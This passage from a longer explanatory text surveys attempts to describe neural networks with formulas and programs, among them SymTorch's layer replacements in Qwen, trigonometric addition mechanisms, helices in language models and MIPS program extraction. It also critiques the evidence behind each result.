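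It seems that the transformer did not learn to compute forces and can predict orbits without them. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each follows an ellipse, and extending an ellipse takes only geometry. The claim about separate laws needs two more tests. One is to repeat the search on a single sample with different random seeds. The other is to add errors as large as the transformer's to the true forces and see whether PySR still finds Newton's law. If it does, the strange formulas reflect something systematic in the transformer; otherwise, they mostly reflect the fitting method.

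### A formula for COVID-19 severity

Medicine offers a case where the function class itself was the problem. Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues (2021), in *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models*, applied Alaa and van der Schaar's symbolic metamodeling, which builds formulas from G-functions, to hospital data from the first months of the pandemic. They used 392 patients and 20 inputs, mostly blood tests, to predict whether a patient would die, enter intensive care or need a ventilator. The black boxes were three collections of decision trees, not neural networks. For one of them, a random forest, the printed formula is

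1/(5.63·exp(0.2293X₀³X₁³ − 0.0488X₀³X₁₀³ + … − 0.0007X₉)).

No clinician could use this formula. The dots stand for most of it, and the rest is in the project's code repository. With 20 inputs, the method has 210 terms for single inputs and pairs, and each can contribute several powers. The first visible term multiplies the cube of X₀ (acute kidney injury) by the cube of X₁ (albumin, a blood protein), and nobody has a clinical intuition for that product. In the apartment-price experiments, lay readers did badly even with eight plain coefficients. Jana and colleagues don't report showing the formula to doctors.

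They interpret it by ranking the coefficients of single inputs. For the random forest, bilirubin ranks first, with a coefficient of 0.009. But all inputs run from 0 to 1, and the largest coefficient for a pair of inputs is 3.81, about 400 times as large. The single-input coefficients therefore give little idea of what drives the prediction.

Bilirubin and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, are among the top five inputs in all three formulas, but not in the models' own importance rankings. This is a warning sign for an explanation of the models, because a formula that relies on inputs the model hardly uses probably misdescribes it. Jana and colleagues instead count it as a discovery, supported by medical research, that makes the models more trustworthy.

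They also don't report fidelity. They compare each model and its formula with the patients' outcomes, using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen severe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mild one. Replacing the models with formulas lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.79, from 0.83 to 0.76 and from 0.82 to 0.75. With only 36 severe cases in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.045. The hospital would have lost some accuracy by using a formula, and the formula is no easier to read than the trees.

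### Failures that nobody publishes

Jana and colleagues published an unreadable formula because they considered it a success. Teams that recognise a failure have little reason to publish it, so we can't estimate a success rate from these cases. The cases also don't show the effect of choosing one function class over another, because neither Cranmer's team nor Jana's fitted a second class to the same model.

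Cranmer and colleagues are unusually open about their failures. They print failed formulas next to successful ones and decline to say in general when the method works. Their results agree with those of *SymTorch*, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be, because Miles Cranmer worked on both and the *SymTorch* study generated its particle data with the earlier study's code.

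Teams could make their case reports much more informative by recording how many networks, lists of primitives and sets of variables they tried before getting the published formula. A formula found on the first attempt is better evidence for its function class than one found on the fortieth.

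## Formulas for parts of language models

Nobody has written a whole language model as a readable formula. A model of heart disease might use age and blood pressure, which readers understand. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, each list has 1,536 entries, which is far too many inputs for a formula search. A single entry also usually has no meaning of its own, so a reader couldn't interpret a formula that used them. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that describe one layer, one neuron or one task.

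### Eight formulas in place of a layer

The two main kinds of layer in a transformer are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that process each token's activations separately. Each of Qwen's 28 MLP layers expands a token's 1,536 activations to 8,960 and shrinks them back, using about 41 million weights. *SymTorch* replaced some of these layers with formulas in the same way as the parts of its physics networks, but first compressed each layer's recorded inputs and outputs with principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the activations, chosen so that the first few components capture as much of the variation as possible. *SymTorch* kept 32 components of the input and 8 of the output, so each replaced layer became eight formulas in 32 variables. The program then expands the eight results back to 1,536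 numbers for the rest of the model.

The experimenters replaced layers with formulas, starting with the layers that mattered least, and measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts text about as well as if it always had to guess among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 10.79. The experimenters compared the formulas with two controls. One kept the original layer but compressed its input and output in the same way, and the other skipped the layer.

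| Layers replaced | Added perplexity, formulas | Compression only | Layer skipped | Speed gained with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

For up to three layers, compression alone harms performance as much as compression plus formulas. *SymTorch* concludes that most of the loss comes from reducing the dimension, not from the formulas. With more layers, the formulas perform better than the original layers under the same compression. This may be because the search fitted the formulas to compressed inputs, while the original layers were trained on complete ones.

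The conclusion doesn't hold for every layer. In the model's second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to the perplexity, but the formulas added 1,982. The cause could be a fraction or an exponential that becomes enormous at inputs outside the 6,000 fitted samples, though *SymTorch* doesn't investigate this.

The conclusion also does not mean that the formulas capture what a layer does. Skipping one layer worsens performance by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of the loss. For up to seven layers, they never recover more than about a third. Some of that recovery may come from the layer's average output rather than from the formulas. Expanding principal components normally adds this average back in, so eight formulas that always returned zero would still restore it. As in Crabbe and colleagues' main results, there is no linear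 baseline to show how much the richer functions add.

The gain in speed comes from removing the large weight matrices, and skipping the layers gains slightly more. *SymTorch* claims that the models with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar-sized models, but its own measurements support this only up to four. With five layers replaced, Qwen has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. (Even this comparison is rough, because the two models split text into tokens differently.)

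### Whether such a layer explains anything

*SymTorch* presents the replacement mainly as a way to make models faster, and it doesn't print any of the layer formulas. Even short formulas would be hard to use as explanations, because each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations. The 40 components of one layer therefore involve 61,440 weights that don't appear in the formulas. That is far fewer than 41 million, but still too many for a person to read.

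Suppose one of the formulas were 0.3·p₄·sin(p₁₇), where p₄ and p₁₇ are the fourth and seventeenth components. A reader would learn that the two components interact, but not what either represents. The texts in which p₄ is high may have nothing in common, because principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by what they mean. The formula would compress part of the layer, but it would start to explain the layer only once someone had worked out what the variables stand for.

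### Formulas fitted to a model's arithmetic

Arithmetic avoids this problem because the inputs are numbers the reader already understands. *SymTorch* asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the ones in a six-digit binary string, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A program extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR fitted a formula to the answers. In the table, ε is a small constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

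| Task | Correct formula | Formula selected, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₁·(1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − ε(x₁ + 1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80)))·x₀ |
| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))) |
| Counting | x₀ + … + x₅ | (1.67 − 0.11x₀)(x₁ + x₂ + (x₁(x₀ + 1.43) − 2.50)(x₂ − 0.53)(x₀ + x₃ − 2.15)) |
| Temperature | 1.8x₀ + 32 | 1/((x₀ − 168.86)(x₀ − 129.65)) + x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) + 33.79 |

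*SymTorch* describes these formulas as mostly correct arithmetic with some systematic errors, but at least two of them, as printed, can't be the formulas the search found. The addition formula multiplies the two numbers, so it returns tens of thousands for 193 + 374. A plus sign is probably missing before the last x₀. The temperature formula converts 30 °C to 32.4 °F instead of 86 °F, so it is probably missing a whole term. The counting formula ignores the last two digits and returns about −4.8 for 000000.

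The multiplication formula makes more sense. For 484 × 726, its result is 165 below the true product of 351,384, an error of 0.05 percent. However, the formula includes a sine, which varies erratically between successive whole numbers of radians and has no role in decimal arithmetic. At x₀ = 132 the denominator is almost zero, and with the printed constants the formula returns about −527x₁ instead of 132x₁. The search may have used the sine to fit a few large individual mistakes. A reader would learn more about the model from a list of those mistakes than from the formula.

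For every task except counting, the Pareto front also contained the correct formula, but the selection rule chose a longer one. The apparent bias therefore depends on the rule as well as on the model. *SymTorch* suggests that the trouble with counting may be related to theorems about what transformers can compute. Those theorems concern inputs of any length, but there are only 64 strings of six binary digits, so a table of the model's answers would describe its counting exactly.

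A class built from digits and carries would probably describe the errors better. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises research in which mistakes in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary. Such an error is much easier to describe in terms of carries than with a smooth function of x₀ and x₁.

### Addition as rotation

The most successful formulas for parts of transformers came from researchers who looked inside the network before choosing the functions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 112 + 3 is 2. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to the network's table of input activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies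 had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them. This suggested sines and cosines as the function class.

The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w is 2π/113 times a whole number k. It then combines two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

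The network thus adds numbers by adding angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Addition modulo 7 with k = 1 shows how this works. Each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The identity for the cosine gives

(−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223,

which is the cosine of 102.9°, two steps round the circle. The scores are then as follows.

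| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(5 + 4 − c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest-scoring answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. With 113 positions and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

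Nanda and colleagues found that this sum of five cosines, with only five fitted weights, explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only those five improved them. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with quadratic formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the error rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy stayed the same.

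Someone who only queried this network could describe its answers perfectly with (a + b) mod 113, which has five nodes and is shorter than the sum of cosines. But this formula gives no information about the scores of wrong answers or the effect of removing a frequency. Which function class is better depends on whether the reader wants to know what the network's answers are or how it computes them.

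### Helices in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same mechanism in three language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they modelled the activations for a number a as a fixed matrix times a vector of nine functions of a. These are a itself and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the modelled activations would trace a helix as a increases. The periods suit decimal numbers because period 10 captures the last digit and period 2 captures whether a number is even.

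They tested whether the models use this structure by running a model on a problem with one number changed and then inserting activations for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the original answer with the real activations and with each approximation. The helix and the polynomial each have nine terms, and the last column uses nine principal components.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Polynomial | Principal components |
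|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 6.65 |

This is a rare direct comparison of function classes inside a language model. For addition, the helix restores 86 percent of the effect and the polynomial 37 percent. For division, the two perform equally well, and nine principal components, which have no formula in *a*, do better than both. So the trigonometric class suits addition and subtraction, but not numbers in general.

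Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to each of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total. Each formula is a sum of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formulas preserved about 75 percent of the performance. With 27 constants per neuron, the formulas have roughly 124,000 constants in total. They are still readable in a way that the principal-component formulas are not, because they all have the same form and all their variables have meanings.

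Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate an important step, the computation that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities to do this. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

### Corrections and rival accounts

Two networks can both use sines and cosines but compute different formulas. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks trained on modular addition use an algorithm they named "Pizza" instead of the rotation described above, which they named "Clock". Pizza adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows. The resulting arrow points halfway between them, and its length depends on the difference between a and b, so the scores also depend on that difference. A single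 network can also run several algorithms in parallel.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative for language models, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule and no general algorithm connects them. The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to, because a neuron that fires when the sum is odd can be described as either a narrow rule or a cosine with period 2.

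*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's internal representations can suggest the wrong formula. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. Because the model arranges the months in a circle, one would instead expect it to rotate halfway round, which would give a formula with a period of 12.

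The evidence for this comes from swapping activations between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In reverse, activations from the August question made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. The researchers traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP only cut it to 86 percent. They studied a single model, so other models may do this differently.

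Training and the task also affect which functions appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic structure emerges. If each number is one token, several strategies work, and the result depends on the optimiser. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that five Fourier components were necessary and sufficient for modular addition and subtraction, but its authors didn't expect the same components for max(a, b), where the answer depends on which number is larger, not on their sum.

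### Programs instead of formulas

Much of what language models do is discrete, such as picking one token out of many, either carrying a digit or not, and repeating steps. A short program with a loop can describe such behaviour more naturally than a closed-form expression.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of programs from small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and keep a running record called the hidden state. The method, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. Next, it groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label them with bits or whole numbers. If this works, a lookup table describes each update, and a symbolic search replaces the table with a short formula. Finally, MIPS puts the formulas inside a Python loop.

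For adding two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit, the program it found applies two rules at every step. Here c and d are the current digits and b is the carry:

- The output is b XOR c XOR d, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise.

To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs of binary digits from lowest to highest: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It outputs 0 and carries 1, outputs 0 and carries 1 again, and then outputs 1. The result is 100, which is 4 in binary. People add on paper this way, and engineers build the same procedure into circuits.

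A polynomial can also express the output rule exactly, but it needs the form b + c + d − 2(bc + bd + cd) + 4bcd. Without a loop, each digit would also need its own formula, longer than the one before. Michaud and colleagues used formal verification to prove that the extracted program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network, which could still fail on lists longer than those they tested.

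MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in January 2024, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but that comparison is now badly out of date. MIPS could not extract a program that finds the largest number seen so far, although such a program is very short. On some tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, which made the search fail. On others, the network stored information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters. A program can therefore describe a task very well and still match a network's internal workings poorly.

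Programs also need meaningful variables to be readable. For the sum of the last five numbers, one version of the extracted code stores the last five inputs and adds them. Another version, extracted before the weights were simplified, contains lines like "next_a = −b + c + 190" and starts from values such as 198 and 483. Both programs have five variables and give the same answers, but only the first helps a reader understand the computation.

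The months example suggests combining both classes. One could summarise Llama's method as a two-line program that computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then looks up the month for 14, with a trigonometric formula explaining the first line. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does the lookup, so writing the second line as "14 mod 12" would be a guess. That exact rule would also hide the model's mistakes. The model got only 82 percent of such questions right for offsets of up to a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer had to wrap around to the start of the year.

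Loops can exaggerate a model's ability in the same way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digits of the two inputs were easy to recover from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Further training improved these representations, but accuracy still collapsed as the numbers got longer. A program that loops over the digits would add numbers of any length correctly, so it would be a poor description of this model.
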